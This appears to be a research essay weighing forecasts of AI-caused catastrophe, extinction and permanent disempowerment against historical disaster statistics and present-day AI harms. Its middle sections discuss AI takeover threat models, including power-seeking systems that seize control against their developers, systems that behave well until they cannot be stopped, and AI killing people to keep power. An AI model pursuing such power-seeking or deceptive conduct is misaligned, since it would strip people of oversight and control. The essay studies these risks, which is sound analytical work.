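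The most common reply to doubts about these probabilities is that decisions rest on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Karger told 80,000 Hours that people in recent policy debates about AI already assume that the risks are above zero and large enough to matter. Suppose a safety rule would do society as much harm as 1,000 deaths and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people. A government that rejects the rule because it expects more harm than benefit is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below two in a million. The government may be right, but citizens can challenge its assumption more easily if someone writes it down. Words like "high" and "low" don't show what probability a speaker has in mind. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that an optimist's figure for extinction from AI was about 15%.

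Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe that making institutions robust against every extreme danger would be extremely expensive, so governments have to set priorities, and to do that they need some idea of what is likely.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who then worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities even to rare events. One benefit is accountability, because stated probabilities let others see who predicts AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because accuracy in the tournament had no connection with views on long-run risk.

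Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay on AI Snake Oil, made perhaps the most damaging reply, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked why governments should not also insist on policies that would do good if the risk were high.

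The disagreement is therefore largely about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can justify choosing 3% over 0.3%, but that does not justify a government in treating the probability as zero. A wide range is still informative if a policy looks good, or bad, at every value in it. Whether a small probability of a vast loss should decide policy is a separate question about values.

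Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast may be low because forecasters expect people to work hard to prevent the disaster. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, for example, is lower if we expect someone to deflect it, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection because the forecast was low. To judge a policy, a government needs to know the risk with the policy and the risk without it. In the tournament's main questions, forecasters gave one overall probability. The Delphi study used two scenarios, but they did not isolate the effect of any particular law.

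## What shape of harm distribution do the forecasts imply?

How expected harm divides between smaller and larger disasters depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated two of these probabilities for AI, the chance that more than 10% of people die and the chance that fewer than 5,000 remain. They also estimated both for nuclear weapons and disease, so we can check whether AI is unusual.

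### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, ends in extinction. For AI by 2100, the medians Hadshar reports give 25% for AI experts (3% divided by 12%) and 18% for superforecasters (0.38% divided by 2.13%). The table compares these with the Forecasting Research Institute's results on nuclear weapons and Williams's results on disease from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The disease figures add the risks from natural and engineered pathogens.

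| Danger by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Disease | 7 biorisk experts | 3.85% | 1.01% | 26% |
| Disease | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

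Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Killing the people there would probably take a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. Some forecasters expected one even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. An AI system that had taken control, by contrast, could in principle keep pursuing survivors.

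The biorisk experts' ratio is about as high as the AI experts', almost entirely because of engineered pathogens. There were only seven biorisk experts, and the organisers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. Still, the contrast between AI and disease is clear only among the superforecasters.

Dividing medians can mislead, just as subtracting them can. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 3%, 0.6% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, the same as the AI experts' medians, and dividing them implies a 25% chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction. But the three forecasters' individual ratios are 75%, 5% and 10%, so the median forecaster puts that chance at only 10%.

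The ratios for AI are much lower over shorter periods. They are 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters by 2030, and 22% and 4% by 2050. Forecasters may have expected later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. Timing could also explain some of the increase, since a catastrophe in 2029 might not lead to extinction until after 2030. The superforecasters' nuclear ratio also rose about ninefold between 2030 and 2100, so growing AI abilities probably don't explain all of the increase for AI.

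### The tail exponent

A power law is a curve on which every tenfold increase in size divides the probability by the same number. In symbols, the chance of at least x deaths is

P(x) = C / x^α

where C sets the overall level and α is the tail exponent. Any two points on a curve give an exponent for the stretch between them:

α = log(P₁ / P₂) / log(x₂ / x₁)

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, ten times as many as the smallest global catastrophe would. The denominator is therefore log 10, which is 1 in base 10. The AI experts thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, so their exponent is log 4, or about 0.6. The superforecasters' exponent is about 0.75 for AI and 1.7 for nuclear weapons.

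An exponent of 1 is the dividing line because a disaster ten times as large is then a tenth as likely, so the product of size and probability stays the same. With an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold increase in size cuts the probability only to a quarter, so the product grows to two and a half times its original value. With an exponent of 1.7, the product shrinks to a fifth.

These differences add up over many steps. If the exponent were 0.6 all the way from accidents with 50 deaths up to extinction, events that killed more than 800 million people would account for about three quarters of all expected deaths, compared with less than a hundred-thousandth if it were 1.7.

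Between the tournament's two thresholds, an exponent of 1 corresponds to a ratio of 10%. Both groups' AI forecasts for 2100 have ratios above 10%, which implies that expected deaths rise towards the top of the scale. Their forecasts for 2030 have ratios below 10%, as do the 2100 forecasts of the people who did best on reciprocal scoring. Among those people, the ratios were 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, which give exponents of 1.3 and 1.1. Whether expected deaths rise with the size of the event therefore depends on which forecasters one trusts and how far ahead they are looking.

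### Adding the 2026 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel extends the curve to much higher death tolls. Its experts' median forecasts for 2050 were 62% for an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage and 2% for a global catastrophe caused by AI. The second threshold requires 16 million times as many deaths, but its probability is only 31 times lower. The exponent between the two thresholds is about 0.2, so each tenfold increase in the death toll reduces the probability by only 38%.

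Neither figure assumes a particular scenario for AI progress, so the two are comparable. Replacing the 2% with the experts' forecast for slow progress gives an exponent of 0.25, and using their forecast for rapid progress gives 0.15. Both of these calculations combine a forecast that assumes a scenario with one that does not, but the curve is very flat in every case.

Some of the 62% must be for events that meet the alternative threshold of $100 billion but kill few people or none. Removing those events would make the curve even flatter, so they don't explain its flatness. If only half of the 62% were for events with 50 deaths, the exponent would fall to about 0.17.

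A single exponent may describe this stretch poorly, because the two forecasts probably concern different kinds of event. The panel expected the smaller disaster to come mostly from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, few of which could kill 800 million people. Suppose there is a 60% chance of accidents that kill at most 10,000 people, and a separate 2% chance of a war or takeover that kills over 800 million. The curve would then drop steeply before 10,000 deaths and stay level at 2% from there to 800 million, and an exponent of 0.2 would describe neither part.

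### Wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks

Historical disasters give some idea of which exponents are realistic. In the mid-twentieth century, Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this with modern statistical methods on 95 wars and found that the larger ones fit. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics. For terrorism, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) gives a figure for attacks with at least 10 deaths.

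These papers express the slope in different ways. Clauset's exponent describes the probability of an exact size, so it is 1 higher than the tail exponent used here. Cirillo and Taleb use one divided by the tail exponent. The table lists them all as tail exponents.

| Kind of event | Events used for the estimate | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, 1823 to 2003 | 0.53 |
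| Armed conflicts in general | 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties, AD 1 to 2015 | 0.67 |
| Epidemics | 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, 429 BC to 2020 | 0.62 |
| Terrorist attacks | Attacks with at least 10 deaths | 1.4 |

The distribution of deaths from natural disasters looks more like that of wars than that of terrorism. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents equivalent to about 0.5 for earthquakes and wildfires and 0.65 for storms.

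The epidemic estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the true value could be above 1. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that they are explained equally well by a log-normal distribution, which looks much like a power law over a limited range but grows steeper as events get larger. Corral's fitted exponent was only 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, and it rose as he raised that cut-off, as expected if the true curve were log-normal. A power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

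Even the smallest exponent in the table is far larger than the 0.2 from the 2026 panel. With the exponent for interstate wars, a 62% chance of 50 deaths would imply about a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, which is one two-hundredth of the experts' 2%. With the exponent for terrorism, the chance would be about one in 20 billion. These are rough comparisons, because the power law for wars does not hold below about 7,000 deaths and the 62% does not refer to deaths alone. But if the experts are right, the sizes of AI disasters must be distributed very differently from those of past disasters.

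### Extinction is a ceiling

The AI exponents of 0.6 and 0.75 between catastrophe and extinction are similar to those for wars and epidemics, but the comparison is misleading because the historical data come from events far smaller than extinction. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the people then alive.

A power law has no upper limit. One drawn through the AI experts' two points would imply a 0.75% chance that AI kills at least 80 billion people by 2100, ten times the world's population. With an exponent below 1, it would also make the average death toll infinite. Cirillo and Taleb point out that this is impossible, since no war can kill more people than are alive. They distinguish the "apparent" tail, which seems endless, from the real one, which must stop at the world's population. In practice the two are indistinguishable until the death toll nears that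 limit.

For the largest disasters, the death toll is a poor measure of how close humanity comes to extinction. A disaster that leaves 5,000 survivors kills only about 11% more people than one that kills 90% of humanity, but the second leaves 160,000 times as many people alive. If the last survivors are hard to reach, the probability should drop sharply just before extinction. On the other hand, a process powerful enough to kill 80 billion people would kill all 8 billion, so some probability could be concentrated at extinction itself.

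The tournament's forecasts for disease by 2100 show such a drop. They are more informative than those for AI because forecasters also estimated the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of people. The first column comes from the main tournament and the others from a later survey, which fewer people answered.

| Pathogen and group | More than 1% die | More than 10% die | Fewer than 5,000 remain |
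|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, superforecasters | 3.63% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered, superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 8.14% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' exponents between 1% and 10% of humanity killed are about 0.6 for natural pathogens and 0.7 for engineered ones, close to the historical estimate for epidemics. Between 10% and extinction, they rise to 2.7 for natural pathogens and 1.9 for engineered ones. The biorisk experts' probabilities for natural pathogens also fall faster near extinction, but those for engineered pathogens fall by a factor of about three at each step.

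Cirillo and Taleb deal with the limit by stretching the scale. They replace each death toll y with

φ(y) = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

where H is the world's population, L is the smallest event they count, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes small numbers but sends H itself to infinity, so a power law can apply to the stretched values without ever predicting more deaths than there are people. With H at 8 billion, a toll of 800 million becomes 843 million, 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, and the death of all but 5,000 people becomes about 114 billion.

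Catastrophe and extinction are then a factor of about 136 apart instead of 10. Cirillo and Taleb's exponent for conflicts on this scale is 0.63. If it held up to extinction, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would have about a 5% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. That is between the superforecasters' 2% and the nuclear experts' 7% for nuclear weapons. The AI figures of 18% and 25% are well above it, and correspond to stretched exponents of about 0.35 and 0.28. The 5% is only a benchmark, because the formula is a mathematical convenience and doesn't account for how hard it is to kill people in remote places. Still, the comparison suggests that both groups thought something about AI makes its catastrophes more likely than wars to end in extinction.

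### Does AI harm escalate, or do forecasters overlook size?

The curves may be flat because AI disasters really could keep growing. Research on war shows how this can happen. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the next, using data from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Because each year's deaths are a multiple of the previous year's, a few wars grow enormous through repeated increases. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

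Escalation does not always continue, however. Civil wars tended to become less intense once they were very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. AI disasters might follow either pattern. An infrastructure failure usually stops spreading once engineers isolate it. An AI system that gained resources with each success would be more like an interstate war, and the resulting disaster could have a flatter curve than any in the past.

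The small AI harms that have already happened may be of little help in predicting severe ones. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) concludes that the worst terrorist attacks are not outliers, because large and small attacks fit a single distribution, so counting ordinary attacks helps to predict severe ones. Nobody has enough data to show the same for AI, and the pattern will not hold if takeover is a separate process from everyday accidents.

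The other explanation is that respondents hardly distinguish between sizes of disaster. The tournament's survey of 478 members of the public looks like an example. The median forecasts were 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for nuclear extinction. The second figure is 20% of the first, a ratio about ten times the superforecasters', and it seems unlikely that the public had special reasons to expect a nuclear war to kill everyone.

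Superforecasters do not seem to have made this mistake, at least for the highest death tolls. They gave AI a ratio of 18%, nuclear weapons 2% and disease less than 1%, so they did not apply the same discount to every danger. Their probabilities for disease also fall at a plausible rate as the death toll rises from 1% to 10% of humanity. But this evidence doesn't cover the range between 50 and 800 million deaths, where the AI curve is flattest and different experts made the forecasts. The 2026 panel would have to forecast several death tolls in that range to show whether its members distinguish between them.

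The forecasting site Metaculus has asked for the conditional probability since 2018, which checks the top of the curve more directly than dividing one forecast by another. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 241 forecasters gave a 45% chance (range 13% to 86%) that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. On the matching Metaculus question about a nuclear catastrophe, 196 forecasters gave a 5% chance. AI thus stands out even when forecasters answer the conditional question directly, and the whole range for AI implies an exponent below 1.

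The exact number deserves little weight. An earlier version of the question's page showed 68% from 226 forecasters. The questions stay open until the end of 2099, so forecasters can expect little reward for accuracy. A 95% fall in population would also leave about 400 million people alive, which is far from extinction.

That earlier page also listed a 30% chance that the population falls by at least 10% within five years before 2100, and a 37% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, comes from AI. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying that by the 68% chance that such a catastrophe kills at least 95% of people gives about 7.5%. On a separate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance. Different people answered each question, but if all the forecasts were right,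 an AI disaster that killed at least 95% of people would have roughly a three-in-four chance of leaving more than 5,000 survivors.

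## How much irreversible harm would leave people alive?

An AI system that seized power permanently might leave billions of people alive. Forecasts of extinction exclude this outcome, and forecasts of global catastrophe include it only if the death toll is high enough. The share of irreversible harm that these forecasts miss depends largely on how likely an AI takeover would be to kill everyone.

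### Deaths in an AI takeover

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people an AI takeover would kill, though its author, Ryan Greenblatt, calls it low-effort and very speculative. A takeover here means that AI systems seize effectively all power, acting against their developers' intentions and under no other human group's control. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive, and that it would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

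The largest danger in this account is industrial expansion. AI systems that built on an enormous scale might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare people might be enough. That motive could be left over from training or come from trade with other powerful beings, such as aliens, who want humans to survive.

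Greenblatt thinks such a motive is about 85% likely to exist and, if it exists, about 20% likely to fail anyway, for instance because rival AI systems are racing and none can delay without falling behind. That gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. AI systems that want to kill people add about 4 percentage points, and killing people to win or keep power adds about 5, for a total of roughly 25%.

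In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average. With eight billion people alive, the deaths divide as follows.

| Outcome of a takeover | Share of takeovers | Share of people who die | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 25% | 100% | 2 billion |
| Some people survive | 75% | About 35% | 2.1 billion |

If AI takeovers are permanent, three quarters of them are irreversible without causing extinction, and these leave an average of 5.2 billion survivors. Counting only extinction would miss these takeovers and about half of the expected deaths.

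This assumes that takeovers are permanent. If people eventually regained control after one in five of the takeovers they survived, the share that was irreversible without extinction would fall from 75% to 60%. Greenblatt also counts changing people against their will until they are effectively someone else as "death", so some of the people counted as dead would still be biologically alive. Greenblatt expects most deaths within a few years of a takeover, but full extinction could take much longer, so a forecast that stops at 2100 might miss some extinctions.

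In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3%. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers caused extinction, as in Greenblatt's ratio, the chance of a takeover would be 12%, including a 9% chance of one that left people alive. But this calculation combines different people's views. An expert who thought every takeover would kill everyone could also have answered 3%, and that forecast would already include every takeover.

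### Would a takeover stop halfway?

Critics most often attack the inference that an AI system that cares slightly about people would let them survive. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that a billionth of all reachable resources could still be an entire galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI system might prefer that humanity live but want the galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that "slight caring" meant caring enough to give up a galaxy, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one. This is true of people, but the dispute is about whether AI systems would have preferences like ours. Another reader put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction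 far more likely.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight the AI system, which would then either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths can rise sharply. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers.

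Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction or leaves a tiny number of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin also expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. These estimates are consistent if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average. In that case, about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a tiny surviving population, and 22% leave more people alive.

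These arguments give stronger reasons to think that a war with an AI system would not stop halfway than to think that there would be a war. AI systems could also gain power without a war, by being useful enough that people handed over more and more decisions, and few would resist. Greenblatt's definition excludes power gained through deals that the AI systems largely keep, so a gradual handover that became permanent would add to the cases in which people survive.

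At the other extreme, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. The institute expects extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. On that view, extinction makes up most of the tail, so extinction forecasts miss little of it. Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should hardly affect what people do, because a takeover would be terrible in either case. But it matters for estimating how many people alive today would die, and how much of the irreversible tail a death toll can measure.

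### From a trillion-dollar failure to permanent disempowerment

Many failures of AI control might never become takeovers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same steps. The table gives their median estimates from May 2023, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

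| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
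| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less than the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States by one estimate. Humanity can survive damage on this scale if people can stop it from growing.

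The two sides differ in the fifth row. Carlsmith thought 40% of such failures would end in permanent disempowerment, while the superforecasters thought 5% would. The next table shows how this difference affects the overall probabilities.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-dollar failure without permanent disempowerment | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% |

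They give similar odds to a large failure that leaves people alive and with some control, but their estimates for the irreversible outcome differ by a factor of ten. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had a similar outlook.

Carlsmith expects most failures to stop short of disempowerment, partly because of how people have responded to earlier dangers. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure might bring recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. But these responses could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from earlier failures, or if careful developers lost ground to careless ones. Some systems might also behave well until it was too late to stop them. Carlsmith also considers a middle case, in which people cannot remove the AI systems and end up sharing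 power with them, but doubts that it would be stable.

Eleven other reviewers of Carlsmith's report also estimated the fifth step, the probability that a large failure is irreversible. Although they had all read the same long argument, their answers ranged from well under 1% to 95%, with a median of 50%.

The method may also push the total down. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith focused on how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The superforecasters' answers give some support to this worry. Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%. If 1% is closer to what they believed, they expected nearly a tenth of trillion-dollar failures to end in existential catastrophe, rather than the fiftieth implied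 by the separate steps.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. The superforecasters' answers later made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of the higher estimate, but did not change it much.

Carlsmith points out that the last row is partly an ethical question, because it depends on whether the AI systems in charge would create a future worth having. The superforecasters put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe below 50%. People would still have lost control for good, so the outcome is irreversible either way, though the loss may be smaller than in extinction.

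Carlsmith's estimate of disempowerment includes extinction. If Greenblatt's 25% for extinction applied to it, Carlsmith's original 5.4% would divide into about 1.4% for extinction and 4% for futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

### The warnings of 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

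Like the surveys of AI researchers, this survey combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, but some respondents separated them in their comments. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were around.

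The median is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for a similar question with no deadline. Much of the gap must come from who answered. People seldom build a career on preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. One critic also complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The survey is good evidence of what many leaders in AI safety believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

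The respondents also worried about a kind of permanent loss that neither Greenblatt nor Carlsmith estimated. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, which could leave nearly everyone alive.

In September 2026, two well-known researchers gave warnings that were easy to confuse. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He meant within the next ten years and considered current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. That same week, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".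 Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported this as support for Hubinger, but people could lose control irreversibly and still survive.

Two months later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if development goes ahead as fast as possible.

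Both men's figures are around 10%, but Christiano's is for takeover and Hubinger's is for extinction. With Greenblatt's ratio, Christiano's 10% would mean a 2.5% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction and a 7.5% chance of one that does not, all from a single year. Hubinger's 10% would mean at least a 40% chance of takeover within ten years, unless he thinks that takeovers usually kill everyone. The popular term "p(doom)", meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe, is ambiguous in the same way. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" for extinction alone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control.

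### Collapse without recovery

A disaster could also be irreversible because the survivors never rebuild, or because they die out later. Ord counts this kind of collapse among existential catastrophes. It could happen without an AI system in charge, for example after an AI-assisted pandemic or a nuclear war.

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, examined the second possibility for three invented catastrophes.

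| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Even if food, water and power systems failed everywhere, survivors could live for a year or more on leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish. Many already know how, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez's best guess is that the population would have to fall to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

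Survivors would also live in scattered groups, and a drought that killed one group would leave others alive. Suppose eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all 800 died out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that groups so large would be so fragile.

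Humanity could in principle recover from 300 survivors, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), though Rodriguez would expect humanity to die out more often than not with so few people. The tournament's extinction threshold was 5,000 survivors, so some of what it counted as extinction might be survivable.

Rodriguez set aside the chance that survivors would stagnate permanently or end up in a lasting dystopia, so the low estimates for extinction do not show that civilisation would recover. The tournament's medians give a sense of how much these outcomes would matter. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe leaves the AI experts with about a 9% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters with 1.75%.

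| Share of these catastrophes with no recovery | AI experts: extinction or no recovery | Superforecasters: extinction or no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1% | 0.40% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.9% | 0.56% |

Even if civilisation failed to recover from one catastrophe in ten, the tail would therefore grow by less than half, whereas Greenblatt's ratio would quadruple it. Leaving permanent disempowerment out of extinction forecasts seems to omit more irreversible harm than leaving out failed recovery, unless takeovers nearly always kill everyone or collapsed civilisations often fail to rebuild.

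Rodriguez's reasoning also assumes that the catastrophe is over and that no second one follows. This fits a pandemic or a nuclear war better than an AI system that is still active, which could threaten every group of survivors at once. If all 800 groups either survived or died together, the chance of losing them all would be 99% instead of 1 in 3,000.

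## Do the harms AI causes now outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

AI already plays a part in fraud, wrongful arrests and air pollution, and some researchers think governments should worry about these harms instead of AI catastrophes that may never happen. Investigators have quantified a few of these harms, so they can be roughly compared with forecasts of catastrophe.

### The case for putting present harms first

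In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models that Margaret Mitchell had written with Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Mitchell thought the letter had the wrong priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Gebru and Bender also criticised the letter.

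Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the case at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that these harms, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat. People have already suffered them and can describe what happened, while extinction is so far only a possibility. Hanna and Bender add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by drawing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios and away from products already on sale.

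In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor matched each future danger in the open letter with a harm that had already occurred. In response to the letter's warning about machines flooding the world with propaganda, they pointed instead to careless use of AI, such as the 77 financial articles that the news site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors. In response to its question about automating every job, they pointed to the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They accepted that people should think about AI's long-term effects, but complained that "sci-fi worries" had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks", including security flaws in existing chatbots. They said that pausing new models would do nothing for people already harmed by existing ones.

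Hanna and Bender's claim that language models have no ability to reason is hard to maintain now that AI has reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the harms they list don't depend on whether the systems can reason, and more capable systems could make several of them worse.

### Which harms can we count?

Some of the clearest figures on AI's current harms are for fraud. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, including $893 million from scams involving AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The AI losses came from 22,364 complaints and averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the average for all cybercrime complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

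The true total is probably higher, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. Many victims never report a crime, and someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone may not realise that AI produced it. But the figure could also overstate the harm AI adds, because a complaint that mentions AI does not show that AI caused the loss. A scammer with an AI-written profile might have taken the same money with one written by hand. Measuring the added harm would require comparing losses with and without AI, which the FBI's complaints do not allow.

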